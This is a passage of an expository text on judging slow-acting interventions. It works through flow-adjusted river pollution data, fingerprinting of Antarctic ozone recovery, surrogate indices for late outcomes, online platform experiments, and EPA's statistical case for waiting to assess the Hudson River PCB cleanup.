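Rivers carry more of some pollutants when they run high, because heavy rain washes soil off the fields. An evaluator with no control river can estimate how pollution varies with flow, then compare each reading with the level expected at that flow. A farm programme that begins in a dry year will then get less credit for improvements caused by the weather.

Adjusting for flow also shortens the time needed to detect the cleanup. If flow explains half of the variance in our noisy river and the persistence is unchanged, that time drops from 23.4 years to about 18.6.

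Adjusting for measured causes such as river flow is weaker than using a control river because it removes only the causes that someone has thought of and measured. A change in fertiliser price, for example, would affect pollution in a control river but would not show up in flow measurements. Adjustment can also remove part of the intervention's effect. If farmers plant trees as part of the intervention, the trees take up water and reduce the flow, so correcting for flow would hide some of what they achieved. Over many years, the relationship between flow and pollution may also change as stored pollution runs out.

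Atmospheric scientists have made similar adjustments to look for recovery in the ozone layer. Chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone and open a "hole" in the layer over Antarctica every spring. Countries agreed to phase them out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. *The signs of Antarctic ozone hole recovery* reported that ozone rose significantly between 2001 and 2013, whether or not the analysis adjusted for certain changes in air movement.

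*Analysis of Antarctic ozone trends from 1979 to 2023* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) estimated trends in the total ozone above Antarctica with a regression that included several chemical and weather-related drivers. From 2001 to 2019, September ozone rose by 1.5 Dobson units (the standard unit for the amount of ozone in a column of air) a year. When the period was extended to 2023, the September trend was near zero. The paper attributes the low ozone of 2021 and 2022 to cold temperatures and unusual air circulation. If the regression had fully removed the effects of weather, adding four years would presumably have changed the trend much less.

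### The Antarctic ozone fingerprint

There is no second Earth where countries kept using CFCs, so *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compared the real atmosphere with simulated ones. Climate scientists call this method fingerprinting because different causes should leave different patterns of change across places and seasons.

Wang and colleagues objected that regression typically assumes each driver has a linear effect, independent of the others, and has to estimate all of those effects from a short record. Researchers can instead simulate the atmosphere's physics and chemistry, changing one cause at a time and running the same years repeatedly.

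The main model was WACCM, which simulates the atmosphere and ocean together. Each set of conditions had ten runs with slightly different starting points, so each run had its own weather. In one set, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases both followed their estimated real course. In another, greenhouse gases stayed at their 1960 level, and in a third, ozone-depleting chemicals did. A fourth set covered 1955 to 1979, mostly before heavy ozone loss. Averaging the ten runs cancels much of the variation due to weather and leaves the response to the chemicals and gases. The differences between runs show how much ozone varies naturally.

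The two causes should have different effects. Fewer ozone-depleting chemicals should raise ozone in the lower stratosphere from August to December, when the hole normally forms. Greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. The decline in chlorine also raises ozone at that height, and in winter, sinking air carries some of the extra ozone down to the middle stratosphere.

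Wang and colleagues derived the observed pattern from a satellite instrument that measures ozone at different heights. They averaged its readings between 66 and 82 degrees south and calculated the trend from 2005 to 2018 for each month and height. In MIT News' *Study*, Wang calls this 15 years of observations, though the trends cover 14 calendar years.

To score the match, they multiplied the observed trend at each height in each month by the simulated average trend, then combined the products into one number. Here is an example with four invented trends.

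| Month and height | Simulated trend | Observed trend | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, lower stratosphere | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| January, upper stratosphere | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| July, middle stratosphere | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| October, middle stratosphere | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The average product is 6. To find out how often weather alone would produce such a score, the researchers removed the average response from each simulated run and scored the remaining trends the same way. If those scores have a standard deviation of 2, the signal-to-noise ratio is 6/2 = 3. A ratio above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

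Months and heights with a large predicted change count most toward the score. In the example, the observed fall in October has no effect because the simulation predicted no change there. A general increase in ozone also raises the score, even if it doesn't match the predicted pattern. A rise of 2 in every row would score 3.5.

For 2005 to 2018, the observed ozone changes matched the predicted pattern more closely than would be likely from natural variation alone (significant at the 5% level). The match was also significant when the predicted pattern came from 19 models instead of WACCM alone.

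The 95% confidence that Solomon and Wang mention in MIT News comes from this test against natural variability. The evidence that CFCs and similar chemicals were the main cause is separate and somewhat weaker. After 2014, the pattern simulated for declining ozone-depleting chemicals alone accounted for over 50% more of the match than the pattern for greenhouse gases alone. The contribution of the pattern for ozone-depleting chemicals was significant at the 10% level, and in some years at the 5% level.

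The choice of end date also helped, since the fingerprint was strongest in 2018, according to MIT News. Wang and colleagues had a reason to stop there, because their simulations did not include the sudden stratospheric warming of 2019, the Australian wildfires of 2020 or the Hunga volcanic eruption of 2022. In their results up to the end of 2023, the match with WACCM was still significant at the 10% level but no longer at 5%. This is better than the near-zero September trend in He and colleagues' regression, though the two studies measured different things.

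### Was this earlier than expected?

In *Detecting the recovery of total column ozone* (2000), Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues forecast that detecting recovery would take 15 to 45 years in most regions, assuming no major volcanic eruptions. They expected the first detections near New Zealand, southern Africa and southern South America. Vyushin and colleagues later forecast dates ranging from about 2030 to about 2045 for the northern middle and high latitudes.

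Detection took 14 years of satellite data, less than any of these forecasts, because the record began when recovery was already under way. It took 18 years if we count from 2000, when Antarctic ozone had roughly stopped declining. That is within the forecast range, near its early end. The forecasts also concerned total overhead ozone, whereas Wang and colleagues' main test used ozone at many heights.

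Measuring ozone separately at each height can make damage much easier to detect, because a column total mixes a clear signal from one layer with noise from the others. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) used a newer version of WACCM to estimate when modern satellites could have detected the original damage if they had existed in 1950. In the tropical upper stratosphere, they could have detected it in 1957. In the total column, natural variation between 1950 and 1960 was at least twice as large as the loss at every latitude, so the damage would have been undetectable.

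Scientists detected ozone recovery long before it will be complete. *Quantifying ozone recovery*, from the International Institute of Refrigeration, cites an official scientific assessment that expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Waiting for full recovery would have delayed the evaluation by almost half a century.

### Can a simulated atmosphere serve as a control?

The counterfactual is only as good as the climate model. A simulated atmosphere is a weaker control than a retrained reference model, which developers can produce by rerunning the real training process. But errors in the predicted pattern would have different consequences from errors in the natural variation.

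If the model predicts the wrong pattern, the real atmosphere will probably match it less well, which makes recovery harder to detect. An incorrect pattern across dozens of months and heights is unlikely to fit by chance. Theory is valuable here because the researchers knew what recovery should look like before they scored the match. A nine-month lag is persuasive evidence about contraceptives for the same reason.

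Underestimating natural variation is more dangerous, because it makes an ordinary fluctuation look significant. Wang and colleagues found that ozone-depleting chemicals make spring ozone in the lower stratosphere more variable, because cold years now bring far greater ozone loss than they used to. The variation in simulated trends there was about 2.3 times as large as before the ozone hole. Estimating noise from the earlier period would have inflated the signal-to-noise ratio in that region to more than twice its correct value.

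After the average response was removed, the simulated variation in the lower stratosphere in spring had almost the same distribution as the satellite readings. This is good evidence that the model gets the size of monthly fluctuations right. It is weaker evidence on whether fluctuations persist long enough to produce a false 14-year trend, and a 14-year record is too short to settle that. Vyushin and colleagues' work on long-lasting correlations in ozone suggests that this persistence matters.

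The 19-model comparison partly guards against a flaw specific to WACCM, though models built on the same science may share mistakes. Neither comparison would reveal a cause missing from all the simulations if it raised ozone in the same months and at the same heights as the decline in CFCs. Nobody has proposed a convincing candidate, and the known omissions, such as wildfires and volcanoes, seem mostly to have reduced ozone and obscured the recovery.

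October measurements give sceptics their strongest evidence against ozone recovery. Kessenich and colleagues reported in 2023 that October ozone in the middle stratosphere had fallen significantly. Wang and colleagues reply that the model predicts little recovery and a lot of noise at that time and height. The polar vortex, the ring of winds that encloses the ozone-poor air, also shifts off the pole in some years, so average ozone over fixed latitudes can fall merely because those latitudes contain more of the vortex. When Wang and colleagues averaged only the air inside the vortex, the decline was much smaller.

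That explanation is plausible, but it came after the decline had been reported. Based on the model, they had also expected a detectable recovery in total ozone for October and November by about 2021, and it has not appeared. They attribute this to the unusual years since 2020, an explanation that more years of data could test. However, they warn that a gap in satellite measurements of the stratosphere is approaching, which would interrupt the height-by-height record the fingerprint depends on.

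## Early indicators in place of late outcomes

All the designs described so far require measuring the outcome itself. If the outcome is a child's adult earnings or a patient's survival, an evaluator with even a perfect control still has to wait years. Evaluators who can't wait often rely on a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the late outcome. For example, cancer researchers use tumour measurements as a surrogate for survival, and schools use test scores as a surrogate for how pupils will do in their careers.

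A treatment can improve a surrogate without improving the late outcome. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Regulators gave it accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, although two large trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

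### Prentice's condition

In 1989 Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. Once we know a person's early measurement, learning whether they had the treatment should tell us nothing more about their late outcome:

P(late outcome | early measurement, treated) = P(late outcome | early measurement, untreated)

The vertical bar means "given". If researchers judge a cancer drug by tumour size, the condition requires that patients with a two-centimetre tumour have the same chance of survival whether or not they took the drug. The condition fails if the drug also damages the heart, because treated patients will then die more often than untreated patients with tumours of the same size.

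The intervention must therefore affect the late outcome only through the early measurement, or surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this condition is not quite enough, because something unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the late outcome. For example, people with plenty of free time watch more videos this week and will probably watch more in six months. A notification can get people to watch more this week, but it doesn't give them free time, so a prediction based on ordinary viewing habits will overstate the notification's later effect. In the worst case, the treatment improves the surrogate and harms the late outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

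### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely captures every way an intervention works. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method uses an experiment that is too recent to have late outcomes, together with past records that contain both early and late measurements but need not show who received any treatment.

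The evaluator starts with the past records and learns how the early measurements predict the late outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index:

index(*s*) = average late outcome of people in the past records whose early measurements were *s*

The evaluator then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups:

estimated late effect = average index of the treated group − average index of the control group

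The prediction can also take account of characteristics recorded before the treatment, such as age.

This method gives the right answer under three assumptions. The treated and control groups must have no systematic differences before treatment, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must together satisfy Prentice's condition. They must also predict the late outcome in the experiment as they did in the past records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. Neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so the data cannot disprove the assumptions.

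### A second path that reverses the sign

Suppose a programme helps unemployed people find work, and an evaluator wants to know how it will affect their pay ten years later. In past records, people who had found a job within six months earned an average of $24,000 in year ten, and the others earned $20,000. In a randomised trial of the programme, 60% of the treated group and 40% of the control group have a job at six months.

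| | Working at six months | Predicted pay in year ten | Actual pay in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 60% | $22,400 | $21,200 |
| Control group | 40% | $21,600 | $21,600 |
| Difference | +20 points | +$800 | −$400 |

The treated group's predicted pay is 0.6 × $24,000 + 0.4 × $20,000. Its actual pay is lower because many of the programme's jobs have evening shifts, which lead 30% of the group to give up evening classes that would have raised their pay in year ten by $4,000. This lowers the group's average pay by $1,200, more than the $800 gained through employment.

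A larger trial would only make the wrong answer more precise. To correct it, the evaluator has to measure the second path as well. If the past records show that staying in class adds $4,000 to later pay, an index with both early measurements gives

(0.20 × $4,000) + (−0.30 × $4,000) = −$400

Athey and colleagues favour using several early measurements. In one of their examples, an advertisement is judged by clicks. A misleading headline can attract clicks from people who have no interest in the product, but those people will probably leave the website quickly, so also measuring time spent on the site reduces the error.

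### Job training in California

To test the index, Athey and colleagues used a randomised trial of a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, in the late 1980s. Researchers had followed 4,405 people in the treated group and 1,040 in the control group for nine years. Over that time, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues hid the late results and tried to predict them. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other Californian counties, then applied it to the early results from Riverside. The table compares this method with the simpler one of assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

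| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 6 years | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The average effect over the first 18 months was almost twice the nine-year average. The index came much closer to the nine-year average because the records from the other counties showed how much of an early advantage in employment people usually keep.

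The result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The other counties ran the same programme in the same state at the same time, although they put more emphasis on training. The nine-year average also includes the first 18 months, so the evaluator had already observed a sixth of the period. With only three months of data, the index was far too low. Without the late results, nobody could have known that 18 months of data would be enough and three months would not. Athey and colleagues therefore propose that researchers build a library of indices that have correctly predicted the late effects of several similar programmes.

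### When the condition is in doubt

Liu and colleagues show how badly a plausible surrogate can perform. They reanalysed a trial of 2,139 adults with HIV that compared the drug zidovudine alone with three other treatments. The late outcome was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, per cubic millimetre of blood after 96 weeks. The surrogate was the same count after 20 weeks.

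Liu and colleagues estimated that the other treatments raised the late count by 62.1 cells, with a standard error of 9.2, without assuming Prentice's condition. When they assumed it, the estimate fell to 31.5 cells and the standard error to 3.9. The second estimate looks more than twice as precise but is probably only half the true effect. Among patients with similar counts at 20 weeks and similar characteristics at the start, those on the other treatments had about 37 more cells at 96 weeks. One likely reason is that patients kept taking the drugs after week 20, so the treatment kept working after the researchers measured the surrogate.

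Liu and colleagues propose a method that relies on the surrogate only as far as the data support it. It starts from the estimate that doesn't assume Prentice's condition and considers mixing in some of the estimate that does. Each mixture gets a score:

score = (apparent bias)² + variance

A mixture's apparent bias is its distance from the starting estimate, after an allowance for noise, and the method picks the mixture with the lowest score. In the HIV trial, the two estimates are 30.6 cells apart. The square of that gap is about 936, while the variance of the starting estimate is only 85, so a gain in precision could not make up for that much bias. The method gave the surrogate-based estimate a weight of 8%, which produced a combined estimate of 59.6 cells.

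The method needs late outcomes for at least some participants, so it can't help an evaluator whose window closes before any arrive. In the HIV trial, 63% of patients had a count at 96 weeks. The method is also less reliable when the condition fails only moderately. In simulations of that case with 1,000 participants, its 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) looks for ways to estimate late effects when an unmeasured cause is present. Kawato (2026), in *Adaptive experiments with observational data*, keeps Prentice's condition and uses past records to decide whom to recruit and treat. In a simulated trial of shopping coupons, planning the experiment around the surrogate index reduced the variance of the estimated late effect by 13%, while planning it around immediate purchases increased it by 10%.

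### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have unusually good evidence on how early and late effects compare, because they constantly run randomised tests in which some users get a changed version of the service and others keep the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed how to predict long-run effects from these tests, which typically last between three days and three months.

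The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. Microsoft researchers, for example, could not find an experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. But the experts acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Platforms usually stop a test early if the result is very good or very bad, so long-running tests are not typical.

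The most detailed evidence that early indicators agree with late outcomes comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 tests of the algorithms that choose what to show each member. Verdicts from an index based on the first 14 days agreed with verdicts based on all 63 days about 95% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the changes had no detectable effect. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always answering "no significant effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The index identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% were also significant improvements at 63 days. The outcome was an average over all 63 days, so it included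 the first 14 days, which the index also used.

Zhang and colleagues still make a reasonable case for the shorter window. If each test finds 65% as many improvements, Netflix needs about 53% more tests to find the same number, and two-week tests could free up capacity for far more than that. None of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index turned out to be significantly harmful at 63 days. This argument works for a company that can run hundreds of inexpensive tests and accept missing some improvements, but it doesn't help someone who has only one river to clean up.

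Early effects sometimes reverse, especially when a platform changes the quality of what people see. Facebook randomly assigned some users to have fewer quality controls in the program that ranks the posts they see. The biggest impact came from switching off the controls on clickbait and on pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than users who still had the controls. An evaluator who stopped at one month would have seen a benefit and missed the reversal.

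A change can also reduce usage at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. When Facebook stopped sending less relevant notifications, people spent less time on the service at first but more after a year.

An early indicator can get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora into nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. A seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019) puts the long-run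 sensitivity to advertising at three times what a month-long experiment would have shown. A company that relied on the first month would therefore have played too many advertisements.

There is no standard correction for estimating a later effect from an early one, since effects can shrink as well as grow. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%.

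All of these tests had randomised control groups, so their errors don't show how much worse the estimates would have been without controls. The errors came from stopping too soon or from treating an early measurement as a late one.

### Learning from past experiments

The workshop experts preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from ordinary user records. In those records, early and late activity are correlated partly because some people have more free time. A randomised experiment spreads those people evenly across the groups, so it can show whether a change that raises early activity also raises late activity.

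Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, predict late effects directly from early ones, using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For a new experiment, they find the past experiments with the most similar effects over the first 20 days. They fit a line relating early effects to the day-55 effect in those experiments, then use it to predict the new experiment's day-55 effect. This method doesn't require Prentice's condition, because the intervention can affect the late outcome through a path that bypasses the early indicators, as long as that path was also present in the similar experiments. But the new experiment must resemble the past ones, and the method needs many past experiments because each counts as only one observation.

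Chance can make early effects in past experiments seem to predict late ones better than they do. Suppose a change does nothing, but the treated group happens to include more enthusiastic users. Both its early and late activity will be higher than the control group's, so the early "effect" will seem to predict the late one. To avoid this, Sigerson and colleagues describe randomly splitting the users in each experiment in half, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. A chance imbalance in one half then can't influence the result in the other.

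### When the early measurement has no control

A surrogate removes the need to wait for the late outcome, but the evaluator still needs to know how the intervention changed the surrogate. Without a control, that change is a guess. In a straight-line index, any error in it carries through to the prediction:

error in late effect = weight in the index × error in early effect

Suppose the job programme had no control group. Everyone who joined was out of work, and 60% had a job six months later. A before-and-after comparison attributes all 60 points to the programme, although 40% would have found work anyway. The index turns this into a gain of $2,400 a year, three times the $800 it gave with a control. Adding the evening classes to the index would lower the estimate to $1,200, but the true effect is a loss of $400, so measuring the second path doesn't make up for the missing control.

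An index that fails Prentice's condition is still useful if there is a sound control. Athey and colleagues show that it correctly estimates the intervention's effect on the index itself, even if this differs from the effect on the late outcome. In the job example, a control would let the evaluator establish that the programme had raised early employment by 20 points, which they can't do without one.

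Better data may not solve the problem. Sigerson and colleagues report that the Pandora researchers compared their experimental results with estimates from various methods that didn't use the randomisation. These methods adjusted for many differences between listeners and tracked the listeners over time, but their estimates of the long-run effect were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

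Without a control, early changes are easier to attribute to an intervention than late ones, because fewer other events have had time to affect the measurement. An evaluator may therefore be quite sure that a cleanup lowered the pollution in a river's sediment and water, but unsure how this will affect the fish.

### Choosing an indicator

An evaluator can start by drawing every route from the intervention to the late outcome and checking which ones bypass the indicator. A route that could cause harm deserves the most attention because it can reverse the verdict. The evaluator should also check whether the intervention continues after the measurement. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to an online service keeps affecting people after the test ends, so early measurements can't capture its whole effect. The same is true of a law or a change in farming.

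The indicator also has to respond, and preferably settle, before the evaluation window closes. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect of advertising on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. A six-month study could therefore measure the full effect on subscriptions but not on listening. But speed alone is a poor reason to choose an indicator, because the fastest ones are often at the start of the causal path, and much can still go wrong before the late outcome.

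An indicator's record in similar interventions where someone measured both the early and the late result is also evidence of its reliability, but a short record proves little. If an indicator pointed in the right direction in all of ten independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate would still be 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 trials without an error, and the limit would apply only to interventions like those in the trials. For example, an index that works for notifications may mislead when a platform changes how it ranks posts.

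The past comparisons also need enough statistical power to detect a disagreement. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index after one month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. Using the index to decide how to treat different customers also gave results similar to using the real long-term outcome, but Sigerson and colleagues note that this second comparison had low power.

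An early indicator that has predicted a late outcome well can stop doing so once people try to improve the indicator directly. Suppose that users who return to a website after seven days tend to stay for months. If the company starts sending everyone a notification on the seventh day, more people will return that day, but they may be no more likely to stay. Similarly, training that directly lowers a model's accuracy on the forget set, the data it is meant to unlearn, may do so without making the model unlearn that data. To check whether an indicator still predicts the late outcome, the evaluator has to keep measuring that outcome in at least some cases, even after the decision has been made.

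## Deciding before the effect can be seen: the Hudson River cleanup

The early indicator for the Hudson River cleanup improved years ago, when dredging removed most of the PCBs from the riverbed. The later outcome is still in doubt because the fish have not become clean as quickly as forecast. EPA has to decide whether the cleanup is succeeding slowly or has failed, and in January 2025 it postponed that decision.

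### The forecast and the fish

From about 1947 to 1977, two General Electric (GE) factories discharged PCBs into the river at Hudson Falls and Fort Edward. The PCBs stuck to sediment, some of which collected behind a dam and spread downstream after the dam was removed in 1973. In 2002 EPA chose to dredge the most contaminated sediment in the Upper Hudson, the 40 miles above Troy, and then monitor the river as it recovered naturally. According to EPA, the dredging removed about 76% of the PCBs in that stretch, more than the planned 65%.

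EPA set a final goal for fish of 0.05 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram, low enough for an adult to eat a half-pound meal every week. It also set interim targets of 0.4, at which the average angler could safely eat one meal every two months, and 0.2, at which the angler could eat one a month. EPA's model forecast that the fish would reach 0.4 five years after dredging, in 2020, and 0.2 after sixteen years, in 2031.

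The fish averaged 0.63 in 2020, 0.71 in 2021 and 0.58 in 2022. These averages clearly missed the first target, but the rate of improvement is hard to estimate because the yearly changes were much larger than the expected decline. At these levels, a decline of 5% a year would lower the average by about 0.03 a year, but the average rose by 0.08 in one year and fell by 0.13 in the next.

### Did dredging work, and is the river recovering fast enough?

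The evidence on the first question is better. In the uppermost section of the river, surface sediment averaged 14 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram before dredging and 1.1 afterwards. EPA had estimated that PCB levels in surface sediment were already falling by 7 to 9% a year. If that had continued for the roughly 15 years between the two sets of samples, the average would have fallen to between 3.4 and 4.7 without dredging. This projection from an old trend has the weaknesses of a single time series, but the gap is large enough to suggest that dredging substantially reduced the contamination.

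The case is weaker for fish. EPA's *Evaluation of Fish Tissue PCB Concentrations* (2024), a draft appendix to the review, compares fish from 2004–2008 with fish from 2016–2021. After adjusting for fat content, it reports statistically significant falls in PCB concentrations of 22 to 68% for almost every species and section of the river. However, the midpoints of the two periods are more than twelve years apart, and a natural decline of 5% a year would alone have lowered concentrations by 47% over that time.

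EPA also samples fish upstream of the factories. Their contamination levels stayed very low, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so little of the contamination is coming from further up the river. But these fish can't serve as a control for the dredging, because they don't show how quickly a heavily polluted stretch would have recovered without it.

EPA says it can't judge whether the cleanup protects people until it knows how fast PCBs in fish have declined since dredging ended. It needs that rate to forecast when the fish will reach the targets. The rate doesn't measure what the dredging achieved. If dredging worked, it lowered the PCBs in a step, and the later decline comes mostly from natural processes such as clean sediment burying contaminated sediment. A slow decline could therefore follow even a very successful dredging project.

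### Why EPA wants ten years of data

EPA designed its monitoring of fish, water and sediment to detect a decline of 5% a year over ten years, with 95% confidence and 80% power. We can work out from these figures how precise the agency expects its estimates to be.

For 80% power in the usual two-sided test, the true trend has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. (The earlier formula used 3.3 because it required 90% power.) At 80% power, a trend of 5% a year therefore corresponds to a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. As with the river in the earlier example, the standard error grows quickly as the record gets shorter.

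| Years of data | Standard error of the yearly decline | Chance of detecting a 5% decline | Chance that the estimate is between 2.5% and 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 points | 26% | 48% |
| 7 | 3.0 points | 37% | 59% |
| 8 | 2.5 points | 52% | 68% |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 80% | 84% |

EPA had six years of data for most of its analysis. With that much data, it had only about a one in four chance of detecting a recovery if the river was improving at 5% a year.

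EPA's *Final Third Five-Year Review Comment Response for the Hudson River PCBs Superfund* (2025), which answers public criticism of the draft review, reports a simulation with a similar result. The agency generated 30 years of artificial fish data in which PCBs fell by 5% a year, using the variance and sample sizes of the real fish samples. It then calculated trends over shorter periods and counted how many were within 50% of the 30-year trend. Between 76% and 93% of the ten-year trends were, but only 49% to 70% of the seven-year trends. The corresponding figures in the last column of the table are 84% and 59%, near the middle of these ranges.

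The simulation supports EPA's claim that six or seven years is too short. It supports ten years less strongly, because it counts an estimate as accurate if it is within half of the true trend, which is a loose standard. If the level in fish fell by 5% a year from its 2022 value of 0.58, it would reach the second target of 0.2 in about 2043. Estimates of 7.5% and 2.5% a year would both count as accurate, but the first would put the date at about 2036 and the second at about 2064.

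The simulation also assumes that the decline stays at 5% a year for 30 years, which EPA doesn't expect. In the model behind the 2002 decision, PCBs in brown bullhead, a type of catfish, fell by 5.8% a year in one section of the river during the first ten years but by only 0.8% during the last ten. Slow declines are harder to estimate in relative terms. If the true decline were 2% a year, only about 42% of ten-year estimates would fall between 1% and 3%.

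Catching more fish each year would have limited benefit because a flood or a warm summer can affect most of the fish in the river at once. A larger sample from that year would only measure the same unusual conditions more precisely. EPA cites work on regional trends by Wagner and colleagues, which found five years of monitoring inadequate no matter how many sites researchers sampled.

### The moving-window analysis

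EPA's minimum of eight years comes from a different calculation, based on data from real fish. EPA took an 11-year record from before the dredging, 1998 to 2008, and treated the trend over all 11 years as the true one. It then calculated the trend for every shorter run of consecutive years. The six-year runs, for example, were 1998–2003, 1999–2004 and so on up to 2003–2008. Finally, it counted how many of the short trends fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the 11-year trend.

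| Species | Windows of 6 or 7 years (11 in all) | Windows of 8 to 10 years (9 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| Brown bullhead | 2 | 5 |
| Largemouth bass | 2 | 6 |
| Yellow perch | 0 | 2 |
| Pumpkinseed | 3 | 2 |

Six or seven years were plainly too few. But across the four species, only 15 of the 36 longer windows passed, so the fish data do not show that eight years are enough. The water samples are better evidence that eight years are enough. At one monitoring station, every trend based on eight or more years passed, and at another, seven of nine did.

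The method also makes longer windows look more reliable than they may be. A ten-year window contains ten of the eleven years that define the "true" trend, so the two trends will usually be similar even if neither reflects the river's trend over several decades. With a 30-year record, the same method might have produced a much longer minimum window.

The calculation is useful for the Hudson today only if PCB levels vary about as much as they did before the dredging. According to its draft appendix, EPA checked this by removing the differences between yearly averages and comparing the variation that remained. That comparison shows whether fish caught in the same year differ from each other as much as they used to, but it can't show whether there are still equally large swings between yearly averages, which make a short trend unreliable.

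Dredging may also have distorted the start of the new record. It stirred up sediment, and PCBs in the fish rose during the work. If they were still unusually high in 2016, part of the decline since then is just that temporary increase wearing off, and a trend that starts in 2016 will make the lasting recovery look faster than it is. EPA expected the river to need at least a year to settle. Leaving out the first two years would avoid most of this problem, but collecting ten usable years of data would then take until 2027.

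### The objections

EPA received about 1,800 comments on the draft. The main submissions came from the Friends of a Clean Hudson coalition, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, New York State's environmental agency, and GE. EPA sorted the comments by theme and did not say who had made each one, so its response does not set out GE's position separately. GE has an interest in the verdict because it is the only company responsible for the site and would probably have to pay for any further dredging.

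Many commenters wanted EPA to declare that the cleanup does not protect people. They pointed out that contamination in fish had not fallen to the first target and that the sediment had barely improved between the two rounds of sampling after dredging. EPA replied that it had built its model to compare possible cleanups, and that nobody should treat the model's dates as a promise. It also said that dredging began later than the model assumed, and that for two of the three river sections the forecast date for reaching 0.4 is still about 15 years after dredging.

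EPA is right that the missed date doesn't prove the cleanup has failed, but it is some evidence that the river is recovering more slowly than expected or started from a worse position. The forecast helped people choose between cleanups in 2002, and meeting it could have counted as evidence of success only if missing it counts as evidence too. Between its two targets, the forecast implied that contamination in the fish would fall by about 6% a year. To reach 0.2 by 2031 from the 2022 level, it would now need to fall by about 11% a year.

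Commenters also argued that the apparent improvement came partly from thinner fish. PCBs collect in fat, so a leaner fish carries less of them even if the river is no cleaner. Suppose a fish with 2% fat contains 0.8 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram, and a few years later a similar fish with 1% fat contains 0.4. The concentration in the fish has halved, but the amount per kilogram of fat is still 40 milligrams. EPA acknowledges that the decline since dredging is less apparent after adjusting for fat. It adds that dividing by fat content becomes unreliable when fat falls below 1%, as it has in many of these fish, because protein then holds a larger share of the PCBs.

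The unadjusted figure matters for health today, because people who eat the fish take in whatever PCBs are in it. The adjusted figure is a better guide to whether the river is getting cleaner and whether the improvement will continue, since fish can't keep getting leaner.

The most interesting objection was about the statistical test. Commenters said that if PCB levels in the fish are hardly falling, the decline will never be statistically significant, so EPA could always say it needs more data and never have to admit that the cleanup is failing.

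This would be true if EPA tested only for a decline. But the same data can show that a decline is too slow. With a standard error of 1.8 points, if the river isn't improving, there is an 80% chance that the ten-year confidence interval will lie entirely below 5% a year. That would be positive evidence of a slow recovery, much as an equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is negligible. EPA would have to decide to run that test and say what happens if the test shows that the recovery is too slow.

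### What EPA will conclude if it can't find a fast decline

EPA replied that by 2027 it will have about ten years of data, enough to tell whether the rate is above or below 5%. "If a trend greater than 5 percent cannot be established," the agency writes, it will conclude that the trend is less than 5%.

That addresses the fear of endless delay, but it treats a lack of evidence for a fast decline as evidence of a slow one. The table gives the chance of each finding after ten years, assuming the monitoring is as precise as EPA designed it to be.

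| True decline per year | Data show some decline | Data show a decline below 5% | Data show a decline above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 80% | Under 1% |
| 2.5% | 29% | 29% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 80% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 7% | 97.5% | Under 1% | 20% |
| 10% | Over 99% | Under 1% | 80% |

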